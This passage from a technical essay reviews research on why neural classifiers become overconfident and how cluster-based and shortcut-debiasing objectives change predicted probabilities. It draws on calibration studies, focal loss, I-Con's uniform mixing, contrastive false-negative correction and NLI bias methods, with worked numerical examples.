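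The evidence for ordinary deep networks is experimental. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with no regularisation term to restrain the weights, and kept training it long after it had fitted the training images.

| Epoch (pass through the data) | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
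| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

On validation images, which it never trained on, the network makes fewer mistakes at epoch 4,000 than at epoch 50, but its log loss is more than twice as high. If all of that loss came from the mistakes, the average loss per mistake would be about 4 at epoch 50 and about 13 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 13 means the network gives the true class a probability of about two in a million.

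Soudry and colleagues argue that the rising loss does not mean the classifier is getting worse, and they advise practitioners to watch the error rate instead. That advice is reasonable for someone who needs only the predicted class, but the rise matters to anyone who uses the probabilities. The previous section split log loss into miscalibration and the entropy of the groups of images that share an output. Multiplying all logits by one number leaves these groups and their entropy unchanged, so any rise in log loss that comes from scale alone is a rise in miscalibration.

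### From training images to test images

A network that classifies every training image correctly with a confidence of 0.9999 is almost perfectly calibrated on those images. It is overconfident if it assigns similarly high confidence to new images but gets, say, 28% of them wrong. Saturation would do little harm on a task where the network almost never errs.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made this a widely discussed problem with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with then-recent networks, including a 110-layer ResNet (a design with connections that skip layers). If a network's confidence were 1 for every image, its ECE would equal its error rate. The last column of the table divides ECE by error rate to show how close each network comes to that extreme.

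| Network and data | Test error | ECE | ECE divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 0.11 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 0.59 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.19 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.5% | 0.25 |
| ResNet-152, house numbers | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.22 |

The ResNet makes far fewer mistakes than LeNet on both CIFAR datasets, but its ratio of ECE to error rate is much closer to 1, the value for a classifier that is always fully confident. The house-number network has a very low ECE, largely because it makes few mistakes. The ratio is also low on ImageNet, possibly because more than a million training images are harder to fit perfectly, which would limit the logits. Guo and colleagues do not report the training errors that would settle this.

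They then varied four factors. On CIFAR-100, they made a ResNet deeper while keeping 64 filters per layer, and wider while keeping the depth at 14 layers. ECE grew substantially in both cases, although classification error tended to fall. In a six-layer network, adding batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside the network during training, raised accuracy slightly but made calibration worse. They also varied the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in the 110-layer ResNet. Calibration kept improving with more weight decay, well past the strength that gave the best accuracy.

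Three of the four results fit the argument about logits. Larger networks separate their training data more easily, and weight decay restores a finite minimum. In a two-class example with lead $s$, adding a penalty $\mu s^2$ to the loss $\log(1+e^{-s})$ puts the minimum at a confidence of 0.991 if $\mu$ is 0.001, and at 0.944 if $\mu$ is 0.01. Neither value depends on how often the network is right on new images, so a penalty can leave a network overconfident or underconfident. Batch normalisation fits the argument less well, and Guo and colleagues write that its effect on the final predictions is hard to pinpoint. They also write that they "cannot claim causality" for any of the four.

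Guo and colleagues tracked a ResNet on CIFAR-100 during training. Test error and log loss both dropped when they reduced the learning rate at epoch 250. Log loss then rose, while test error fell further, from 29% to 27%. They conclude that the network trades reliable probabilities for accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, removed most of the calibration error in most of their networks. This is further evidence that the main problem was the scale of the logits.

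### Which images the extra confidence reaches

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and calculated the test loss separately for correct and incorrect predictions. From epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the loss rose for incorrect predictions but kept falling for correct ones. The outputs became more concentrated on one class in both groups, as would happen if the logits grew, because scaling up the logits raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right.

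The appendix to *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* shows the network's confidence on the training images in the same run. The network classified all of them correctly by epoch 300, but its confidence on some of them still rose from lower bins into the highest bin between epochs 300 and 350. Training accuracy could not improve any further, so the network could lower the loss only by becoming more confident.

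To test whether growing weights are responsible, Mukhoti and colleagues changed the loss. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the probability of the true class $q_y$ rises:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-q_y)^{\gamma}\log q_y.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the gradient of focal loss is 85% of the cross-entropy gradient at $q_y = 0.5$, but only 10% at $q_y = 0.95$. Images that the network already classifies confidently therefore contribute little to weight growth. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, the network trained with cross-entropy at first had smaller last-layer weights than the networks trained with focal loss. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, around when miscalibration set in, and the focal-loss networks ended up better calibrated. Because only the loss changed, this is stronger evidence for the role of weight growth than a correlation across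 architectures. It does not completely isolate the effect of the weights, since focal loss also changes which images most influence learning. Like cross-entropy, focal loss has no minimum at finite weights on separable data, so it slows weight growth without stopping it.

Stopping training earlier also limits the growth. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, the cross-entropy network was better calibrated on test images but misclassified significantly more of them.

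The comparison of cross-entropy and focal loss was repeated on a model with only two weights, because batch normalisation and weight decay make the weights of a deep network hard to interpret. The training set contained 4,000 points in two dimensions, drawn from clusters belonging to two classes, with 10% of the labels flipped. Both losses led to the same decision regions, but the weights and logits became much larger with cross-entropy, and the model trained with it made nearly all of its mistakes with a confidence above 0.9.

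With 10% of the labels flipped, the data in this experiment are not separable, so cross-entropy has a finite minimum and the weights must eventually converge. No prediction on such data should have a confidence above 0.9, but the logistic function approaches 1 for any point far enough from the boundary, and the model's two weights cannot make it level off at 0.9. Part of the overconfidence therefore comes from the shape of the model, which limits what can be concluded from the experiment. It still shows that two models with the same decisions can differ widely in confidence because their weight vectors differ in length.

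The cause of overconfidence is not fully settled. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have hypothesised or observed a link with overfitting, and cites conflicting reports on whether changes to training reliably help.

### Overconfidence when the data are plentiful

Overconfidence can also arise without separable training data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved this for logistic regression, the two-class version of a linear softmax classifier, in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. They assume conditions that favour calibration: a logistic model with true weights $w_\star$ generates the labels, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the number of examples $n$ is much larger than the number of weights $d$. When $n$ and $d are both large, the fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence between 0.5 and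 1, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

Their proof rests on an exact formula. Let $\hat w$ be the fitted weights, $\theta$ the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_\star$, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $Z$ a standard normal variable. When the model predicts a probability $p$, the actual probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \sin\theta\,\|w_\star\|\,Z\right)\right].$$

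A classifier fitted to a finite sample picks up some accidental patterns, which turn its weights away from the true direction and add length that carries no information about the class. For example, if the true weights have length 1 and the fitted weights point 18 degrees away from them, a prediction of 0.9 is correct 88.6% of the time when the fitted weights also have length 1, but only 84.7% when they are 20% too long.

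Simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples matched the theory closely. Bai and colleagues then fitted a softmax model to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, which do not follow the normal distribution the theory assumes, and again found overconfidence. The overconfidence was even greater when they replaced the true labels with labels sampled from an already fitted model, which guarantees that a correct model exists.

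This effect comes from overly large weights, as does the growth on separable data, but it is limited in size and shrinks as data accumulate. It is small for a model with 100 examples per weight. The theorem also assumes no regularisation, and Bai and colleagues note that a penalty on the weights will generally reduce the effect. A calculation for logistic regression with ample data therefore cannot explain the 15-point gap they quote for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, which had a mean confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 15.0% for that network, which is as low as this gap allows, so the network must have been overconfident in practically every bin.

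Even in this simple setting, models are not always overconfident. Bai and colleagues made the model underconfident by replacing the logistic function with a specially constructed curve that bends upwards just above 0.5. The effect was weak and appeared only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

### Length and distance in the last layer

The last layer computes the logit of class $k$ as $f^\top w_k$, the dot product of the image's feature vector $f$ and the weight vector $w_k$, so longer feature vectors saturate the output just as longer weight vectors do.

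Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, describe this layer geometrically. K-means is a clustering method that alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of several centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points. The proof begins by adding one vector $v$ to every $w_k$. This adds the same amount to all logits, so the probabilities stay the same. If the features have enough dimensions, some $v$ gives all the shifted vectors $Z_k = w_k + v$ equal length. In the squared distance

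$$\|f - Z_k\|^2 = \|f\|^2 - 2f^\top Z_k + \|Z_k\|^2,$$

only the middle term then differs between classes, so the class with the largest logit is the one whose centre $Z_k$ is nearest.

The paper's title overstates what this proof shows. The proof covers the assignment step of k-means, but the centres come from trained weights and need not be cluster means. The proof also does not address the training loss, so it cannot explain why logits grow.

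Softmax confidence is a poor measure of how typical an image is of its class. If two classes have centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a feature vector of (1, 0) lies on the first centre and has a confidence of 0.73, while a feature vector of (5, 0) is four units from that centre and has a confidence of 0.993.

Hess and colleagues therefore propose a "Gauss network" whose output for class $k$ is $\exp(-\|f - C_k\|^2)$, where $f$ is the input's feature vector and $C_k$ is the mean feature vector of the class. The output is largest when $f$ is at this centre and falls towards 0 as $f$ moves away in any direction. They train the features further to lie close to these centres. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary networks had accuracies between 92.5% and 95.0% and a mean confidence of 0.97 or 0.98. The Gauss networks had almost the same accuracies, with mean confidences between 0.70 and 0.81.

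Hess and colleagues regard the lower confidence as desirable because accuracy did not suffer, but lower confidence is not evidence of better calibration. The new outputs do not add up to 1 and are not probabilities, and the paper reports no ECE. If read as probabilities, they are 12 to 23 percentage points too low on average, whereas the softmax confidences are about 3 to 5 points too high. The new output did help against deliberate attacks that changed one well-chosen pixel, which caused errors on 33% to 52% of the images with the ordinary networks and on 5% to 18% with the Gauss networks.

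### Inputs far from the training data

Features can also become long because the input itself is extreme. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each. If one multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\beta$, the result eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point on, the logits are

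$$z(\beta x) = \beta V x + a,$$

with a fixed matrix $V$ and a fixed vector $a$. The differences between logits then grow in proportion to $\beta$, and the confidence approaches 1 for almost every direction. The only condition is that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which Hein and colleagues expect of practically any trained network.

The theorem makes no assumption about separable data, labels or the training loss. It also holds when the weights are small, although inputs must then lie further out to reach the same confidence. Dividing the logits by a fixed number likewise only increases the distance needed. The result comes from the architecture. By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distance to the training points, gives each of $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$ far from all of these points.

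The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a photograph cannot be scaled up indefinitely. It also does not bear on ordinary test images, which come from the same source as the training data. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give uniform outputs on noise images, which lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs while keeping test error on the original task similar. Within the range of real images, training can therefore change what the architecture would otherwise produce.

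### When networks are underconfident

Many recent models are underconfident, as the section on distribution shift describes. This does not contradict the argument about logits, because logits do not always grow in deep networks. They tend to grow under one training objective when the targets are one-hot, the training data are separable, training lasts long enough and the weights are not strongly penalized.

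The appendix to *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* compares networks that differ only in their training loss. For each of 11 combinations of network and dataset, Mukhoti and colleagues searched for the logit divisor that gave the lowest ECE. A divisor above 1 means that the logits were too large, and one below 1 that they were too small. With cross-entropy, the best divisor was between 1.4 and 3.4 in all 11 cases. With label smoothing, which softens the one-hot targets, it was below 1 in several.

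Focal loss overcorrected most in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The best divisor was 1.8 after training with cross-entropy and 0.5 after training with focal loss at $\gamma = 3$, so the focal-loss network was underconfident. Before any rescaling, its calibration error, measured with equal-mass bins, was 16.0%, compared with 7.3% for the overconfident cross-entropy network.

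## Cluster-based objectives and the meanings of bias

The argument that training makes logits grow relied on one-hot labels. A clustering network's targets instead describe pairs of images, so whether its outputs saturate depends on how the loss relates pairs to cluster assignments and which pairs the target omits. These omissions are the bias that Alshammari and colleagues set out to correct.

### From neighbours to cluster assignments

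Their loss compares two distributions for every image $i$. The supervisory distribution $p(j|i)$ is the target, fixed before training, and gives the probability that image $j$ counts as a neighbour of $i$. The learned distribution $q(j|i)$ is the same probability as the network's cluster assignments imply it. The loss is the average divergence between them over all $N$ images:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|i)\,\|\,q(\cdot|i)\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j p(j|i)\log\frac{p(j|i)}{q(j|i)}.$$

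For clustering, the target lists $k$ neighbours for each image, which are altered copies of it and its nearest neighbours in feature space. Each listed neighbour has probability $1/k$, and every other image has probability 0. The learned distribution is

$$q(j|i) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\phi_{ic}\,\phi_{jc}}{\sum_k \phi_{kc}},$$

where $\phi_{ic}$ is the probability that image $i$ belongs to cluster $c$. One can read the formula as a draw in two steps. Pick a cluster for image $i$ according to its assignment, then pick an image from that cluster, favouring images that belong to it strongly. The denominator is the cluster's total assignment, or its expected size, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

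The table shows four images in two clusters. Both clusters have a total assignment of 2.

| Image | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Probability of a draw starting from image 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The entry for image 2, for example, is 0.9 × 0.8 / 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.37. Because an image can also draw itself, the target counts each image as its own neighbour. Suppose images 1 and 2 are also neighbours, as are images 3 and 4. The target for image 1 is then (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and its divergence is 0.25. If the network saturates, assigning images 1 and 2 entirely to cluster 1 and images 3 and 4 entirely to cluster 2, the learned distribution equals the target and the divergence falls to 0.

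Putting all four images into cluster 1 gives every draw a probability of 0.25 and raises the divergence to 0.69. Each image that joins a cluster increases the denominator, which lowers the probability of drawing any particular member. Alshammari and colleagues therefore call the loss self-balancing, and it needs no separate term like the one SCAN uses to spread images over the clusters. When all clusters have the same total, $q(j|i)$ is the dot product $\phi_i^\top\phi_j$ multiplied by $C/N$, so its logarithm differs from the one in the SCAN loss only by a constant.

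Saturation is risky when the list of neighbours contains mistakes. If the target also listed image 3 as a neighbour of image 1, the saturated network would give that pair a probability of 0 while the target gave it a positive probability, and the divergence would be infinite.

### Hard assignments in k-means

Alshammari and colleagues derive their formula for $q$ from a probabilistic version of k-means. Each point $x_i$ belongs to cluster $c$ with probability $\phi_{ic}$, and the loss is

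$$L_{\text{k-means}} = \sum_i\sum_c \phi_{ic}\,\|x_i-\mu_c\|^2,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the centre of cluster $c$. With the centres fixed, each point contributes a weighted average of its squared distances to them. An average cannot be lower than its smallest entry, so the best assignment puts all the weight on the nearest centre. If the squared distances are 1 and 4, an assignment of (0.7, 0.3) costs 1.9 and an assignment of (1, 0) costs 1. Moving the centres to the new cluster means can only lower the loss further, so for every soft solution there is a hard one that is at least as good. This remains true when the choice is almost a tie. A point with squared distances of 1.00 and 1.01 also gets a probability of 1 for the nearer cluster, so these probabilities do not measure uncertainty.

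When every centre is the weighted mean of its cluster, the same loss can be written in terms of pairs:

$$L_{\text{k-means}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j q(j|i)\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2.$$

(The corresponding formula in *I-Con* has a minus sign, apparently a slip, because it would reward grouping distant points.) If $p(j|i)$ is a Gaussian function of the distance between the points, it follows that

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot|i)\,\|\,p(\cdot|i)\big) = w\,L_{\text{k-means}} - \sum_i H\big(q(\cdot|i)\big) + \text{constant},$$

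with a weight $w$ that is larger for narrower Gaussians. K-means thus minimises a divergence plus a penalty on the entropy of $q$, and Alshammari and colleagues attribute its hard assignments to this penalty.

Their clustering loss has no such penalty, and it puts $p$ first in the divergence, whereas the k-means identity puts $q$ first. The proof that k-means favours hard assignments therefore does not apply to it. Whether the clustering loss favours saturated outputs depends on the target, as the examples with four images show.

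### Neighbours missing from the list

A target of 0 treats an image as certainly not a neighbour, even if it belongs to the same class. ImageNet has more than a thousand photographs per class on average, and Alshammari and colleagues use only the three nearest neighbours of each image, along with altered copies and a few neighbours of neighbours. Each image's list therefore omits nearly all the other photographs of its class. Researchers call these missing pairs false negatives.

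The number of false negatives in a training step depends on the number of classes. In a random batch of 4,096 images, an image has about four others from its own class if there are 1,000 classes, and about 410 if there are ten.

A pair with a target of 0 adds nothing to the sum in the loss, because $p(j|i)$ multiplies the logarithm. It still affects the loss because the entries of $q$ must add up to 1, so any probability given to an unlisted image leaves less for the listed ones. Suppose all four images in the example show cats, but the target lists only the pairs 1–2 and 3–4. The network still lowers its loss by separating the pairs, and becomes more confident in a split that does not exist.

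### The correction in contrastive learning

The same problem had already come up in contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce feature vectors instead of cluster assignments. The network learns to give an image $x$ and an altered copy of it similar vectors, and to give $x$ and $N$ randomly drawn images, the negatives, dissimilar ones. With $s^+$ as the dot product between the vectors of the positive pair and $s_n$ as the dot product with negative $n$, the loss for one image is

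$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_{n=1}^N e^{s_n}}.$$

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct the sum over the negatives without using labels. Let $\tau^+$ be the probability that a randomly drawn image has the same class as $x$. If $A$ is the average of $e^s$ over all images, $A^+$ its average over images of the same class, and $A^-$ its average over images of other classes, then

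$$A = \tau^+A^+ + (1-\tau^+)A^-.$$

The network needs $A^-$, which it cannot sample without labels. But it can estimate $A$ from random images and $A^+$ from altered copies, and solve for the rest:

$$g = \max\left\{\frac{A-\tau^+A^+}{1-\tau^+},\; e^{-1/t}\right\}.$$

The corrected loss replaces the sum over the negatives with $Ng$. The lower limit $e^{-1/t}$, where $t$ is the temperature, is the smallest value the true average can have. This limit prevents sampling error from making the estimate negative.

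For example, if the average over random images is 1.2, the average over altered copies is 2.5, and $\tau^+$ is 0.1, then the corrected average is (1.2 − 0.25) / 0.9 = 1.06. The uncorrected loss therefore overstates the similarity of the true negatives by about 14%.

Chuang and colleagues tested the features by training a linear classifier on them. On STL10, an image collection with ten classes, the correction raised accuracy by 4.26 percentage points. On 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy from 73.6% to 74.6% with $\tau^+$ at 0.01, the correct value for 100 equally common classes, but only to 73.9% with $\tau^+$ at 0.005. The gain should be smaller with 100 classes than with ten, because a random negative is then rarely a false one. On CIFAR-10, they also trained an ideal network, using the labels to draw negatives only from other classes. In plots of the features, the corrected network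 came closer than the standard one to the ideal network's separation of the classes.

The correction assumes that every class is about equally common. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out that Chuang and colleagues treat the probability of a false negative as one constant, and lets it vary between samples instead. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) combines the correction with a preference for negatives that resemble the image, where false negatives should be most common. On STL10 the combination had the highest accuracy, and the two techniques performed about equally well alone. All these experiments evaluate the features by the accuracy they make possible. They do not measure calibration, because the networks do not output class probabilities.

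Alshammari and colleagues object that the correction stops $q$ from being a probability distribution. In the example with ten negatives, the positive pair contributes 2.5 and the negatives contribute 12, but the corrected denominator is 2.5 + 10.6 = 13.1. Dividing each image's term by that denominator gives 0.19 for the positive and 0.92 for the ten negatives together, which add up to 1.11 instead of 1.

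This does little harm in contrastive learning, because the loss uses only the entry for the positive, which still lies between 0 and 1. It matters more in clustering, where the divergence requires a probability for every image. Alshammari and colleagues also found that training diverged when they combined the correction with a Student's t-distribution, a heavy-tailed alternative to the usual Gaussian form of $q$.

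### Uniform mixing

Alshammari and colleagues change the target instead, by mixing a uniform distribution into it:

$$\tilde p(j|i) = (1-\alpha)\,p(j|i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

The debiasing weight $\alpha$ is the share of the target probability that the formula divides equally among $N$ images. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $N = 4$, the target (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). The new target still adds up to 1, and no image has a probability of 0.

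Changing only $p$ in this way is target-side mixing. Two-sided mixing makes the same change to the learned distribution before comparing them:

$$\tilde q(j|i) = (1-\alpha)\,q(j|i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

The two variants ask different things of the network. With target-side mixing, the cluster assignments themselves have to reproduce the uniform share. With two-sided mixing the formula supplies it, and because

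$$\tilde p(j|i) - \tilde q(j|i) = (1-\alpha)\big(p(j|i)-q(j|i)\big),$$

the loss is zero exactly when $q$ equals the original target.

*I-Con* is inconsistent about which variant it proposes. In arguing against Chuang and colleagues, it recommends leaving $q$ unchanged and putting the uncertainty into $p$. But its overview of methods defines its own clustering method with the mixture in both $p$ and $q$, and this two-sided mixing gave the largest gains in accuracy. The caption of the histograms that support the calibration claim gives $\alpha = 0.4$ but does not name the variant. The objection to the contrastive correction does not apply to two-sided mixing, because the mixed $q$ still sums to 1.

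Uniform mixing is also a much less precise correction for false negatives, because for a photograph of a cat it gives a missing cat photograph the same extra probability as a photograph of a truck. With 1,000 equally common classes and $\alpha = 0.6$, the mixture assigns only about 0.0006 of the target's total probability to images of the same class and 0.5994 to images of other classes. If all the listed neighbours were correct, mixing reduces the target's probability on the right class from 100% to about 40%.

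The values used for $\alpha$ are so large that it is hard to interpret as an estimate of how many negatives are false. Alshammari and colleagues advise in an appendix that for a small number of classes $\alpha$ should scale like the inverse of that number, which would suggest a value near 0.1 for ten classes. But on CIFAR-10 they tried values from 0.2 to 0.6, and for ImageNet clustering they recommend 0.6 to 0.8. If mixing helps at such weights, it probably does so mainly by making the target less certain, and only slightly by restoring missing neighbours. They compare it to label smoothing, which softens targets that may contain no errors.

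### Neighbour propagation

Their other replacement adds probability where missing neighbours are likely to be. If B is a neighbour of A and C is a neighbour of B, then A and C may well belong to the same class even though neither is on the other's list. Let $P$ be the matrix with the entries $P_{ij} = p(j|i)$. Its square contains the probabilities of reaching each image in two random steps, its cube those for three steps, and so on. Neighbour propagation adds these matrices and rescales the rows:

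$$\tilde P \propto P + P^2 + \dots + P^k.$$

A simpler version gives the same probability to every image that one can reach within $k$ steps.

Suppose four photographs form a chain in which A and B, B and C, and C and D are neighbours. The target for A then changes as follows.

| Target for A | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed neighbours only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to two steps | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
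| Up to two steps, equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Up to three steps | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Unlike uniform mixing, propagation depends on image content, and with short walks most pairs keep a target of 0. But it can also treat images from different classes as neighbours. If 80% of the listed pairs share a class and the errors are independent, only about 64% of two-step chains and 51% of three-step chains stay within the class throughout. Alshammari and colleagues obtained the best clustering accuracy with short walks, and suggest that longer ones may dilute the information from the closest neighbours.

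Both replacements count as debiasing in *I-Con*, and the full clustering method uses both. The histograms vary only the uniform share $\alpha$, so they provide no evidence about how propagation affects calibration.

### Debiasing against shortcuts

The word has other meanings elsewhere in machine learning. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses "de-biased" for corrected estimates of calibration error, like the one Kumar and colleagues analysed. More often, debiasing means training a classifier not to rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

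Natural language inference has well-known examples. The task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the training pairs and often created contradictions by adding "not", so a model can do well by looking for negation. It can also learn to predict entailment whenever two sentences share most of their words, and then wrongly conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor.

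He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, train two models to counter this. They first train a biased model that sees only insufficient features, such as the second sentence alone or the overlap between the words. They then freeze it and train the main model with the logits of both models added together. Because the softmax turns sums of logits into products, the combined probability of class $y$ is

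$$p_a(y) \propto p_s(y)\,p_d(y),$$

where $p_s$ comes from the biased model and $p_d$ from the main model. The gradient at the main model's logits is again the output minus the target, but the output is now $p_a$.

Suppose the main model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to entailment, 0.3 to neutral and 0.2 to contradiction, and the label is entailment. The gradient then depends on the biased model.

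| Output of the biased model | Combined output | Gradient at the main model's logits |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.990, 0.006, 0.004) | (−0.010, 0.006, 0.004) |
| Uniform: (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | (−0.500, 0.300, 0.200) |
| Wrong and confident: (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (0.017, 0.977, 0.007) | (−0.983, 0.977, 0.007) |

When the shortcut already predicts the label, the gradient almost disappears and the main model learns little from the example. When the biased model has no information, the main model trains normally. When the biased model is confidently wrong, the gradient is about twice as large. The vanishing gradient is deliberate here, whereas Alshammari and colleagues present vanishing gradients as a problem that their debiasing relieves.

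He and colleagues tested the method on sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. They measured the F1 score of BERT, a pretrained language model. F1 combines the share of "no entailment" predictions that are right with the share of true "no entailment" cases the model finds. On pairs with the same words in a different order, the score rose from 7.8 to 70.9 when the biased model used word overlap. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. The method fails if the shortcut correctly predicts every training label, because the main model receives no gradient.

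This correction requires a biased model that captures the shortcut, and it changes the training signal separately for each example. Uniform mixing, by contrast, applies the same weight to every image and needs no information about any of them.

### How the biased model's calibration matters

The biased model's probabilities determine how much the main model has to learn from each example. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, show that errors in these probabilities can damage the result. With enough data, the main model learns

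$$p_d(y) \propto \frac{P(y\,|\,x)}{p_s(y)},$$

where $P(y|x)$ is the actual class probability in the training data.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and the meaning of a sentence pair makes entailment 60% likely, while a shortcut alone makes it 90% likely. If the two are independent given the class, entailment has a probability of 0.93 in the training data. A calibrated biased model assigns entailment 0.90, and dividing by its probabilities leaves 0.60, the probability based on meaning alone. An overconfident biased model assigns it 0.98, and the division leaves 0.22. The main model then predicts no entailment, which contradicts both the meaning of the sentences and the training data.

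Xiong and colleagues prove that the main model's prediction differs from the best prediction on the training distribution exactly when the biased model's probability for that class is higher than the actual probability, as 0.98 is higher than 0.93 here. They also prove that once the biased model's calibration error passes a threshold, any further increase makes the main model agree less often with the true relation between meaning and label. The threshold is lower when that relation is uncertain.

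They therefore recalibrate the biased model before using it, with either temperature scaling or Dirichlet calibration, which fits a linear transformation of the logarithms of its probabilities. On a fact-checking dataset, Dirichlet calibration lowered the biased model's calibration error, averaged over classes, from 7.1% to 1.7%. The main model's accuracy on test data without the shortcut rose from 62.3% to 65.7% with the method of He and colleagues.

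Accuracy on the sentence pairs with high word overlap rose from 66.5% to 69.8%, but individual runs varied by several points. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 62.7% with a method that also learns how strongly to weight the biased model. Xiong and colleagues note that this method does not meet the assumptions of their theory. Their results for image classification were inconsistent, possibly because image classes are less disputed than those of sentence pairs.

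### Whether the main model becomes calibrated

The calibration errors in these experiments are for the biased model, which nobody uses after training. Xiong and colleagues compare accuracies for the main model. Even in theory, the main model's calibration depends on the test data. In the example with the calibrated biased model, the main model gives entailment a probability of 0.60. This is correct wherever the shortcut carries no information, but far too low for similar pairs from the training distribution, where entailment holds in 93% of cases.

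Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, address the main model's confidence directly. They first train a teacher, a model of the same kind, on the ordinary labels, and then use its output probabilities $\hat p$ as soft targets for the main model. For each example, they soften the targets according to the probability $\beta$ that a biased model gives the true label:

$$\text{target}_j = \frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

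If $\beta$ is 0, the teacher's output does not change. If $\beta$ is 0.8, a confident output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.47, 0.26, 0.26), and as $\beta$ approaches 1, the target becomes uniform. The formula is equivalent to dividing the teacher's logits by $1/(1-\beta)$, so it works like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each example.

Of these shortcut methods, this method is the closest to uniform mixing, because it makes targets less certain without removing examples from training. Utama and colleagues report that it brings the main model's confidence closer to its accuracy, which they count as an advantage over methods that combine the outputs of two models. Accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1% on pairs with high word overlap and stayed at 84.3% on ordinary test data. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) uses the same kind of soft target to discourage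 overconfidence on biased examples, but with a shallow model instead of one designed around a known shortcut. Because the improvement in calibration comes from a method designed to soften targets, it can't be expected from shortcut debiasing in general.

More recent comparisons focus on worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut where a classifier does worst. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports that ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on a bird dataset where the background hints at the class, but only 72.6% in the worst group, and that one existing method raised worst-group accuracy to 90.4%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes uncorrected networks that misclassified almost every test image in groups where the shortcut misleads, although they had often classified all the training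 images in those groups correctly. Worst-group accuracy depends only on the predicted class, so it can rise to 90% while the classifier's confidence in its remaining mistakes stays close to 1.

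## What debiasing does to the maximum predicted probability

Mixing a uniform distribution into the training target makes the target less certain, and a network that learns to match it becomes less certain too. How much the network's confidence falls depends on whether the mixing applies to the target alone or to both distributions. Whether the lower confidence is better calibrated also depends on how often the clusters match the true classes. Alshammari and colleagues measured accuracy in detail and showed the confidences in one figure, but did not measure how the two relate.

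### The ImageNet experiment

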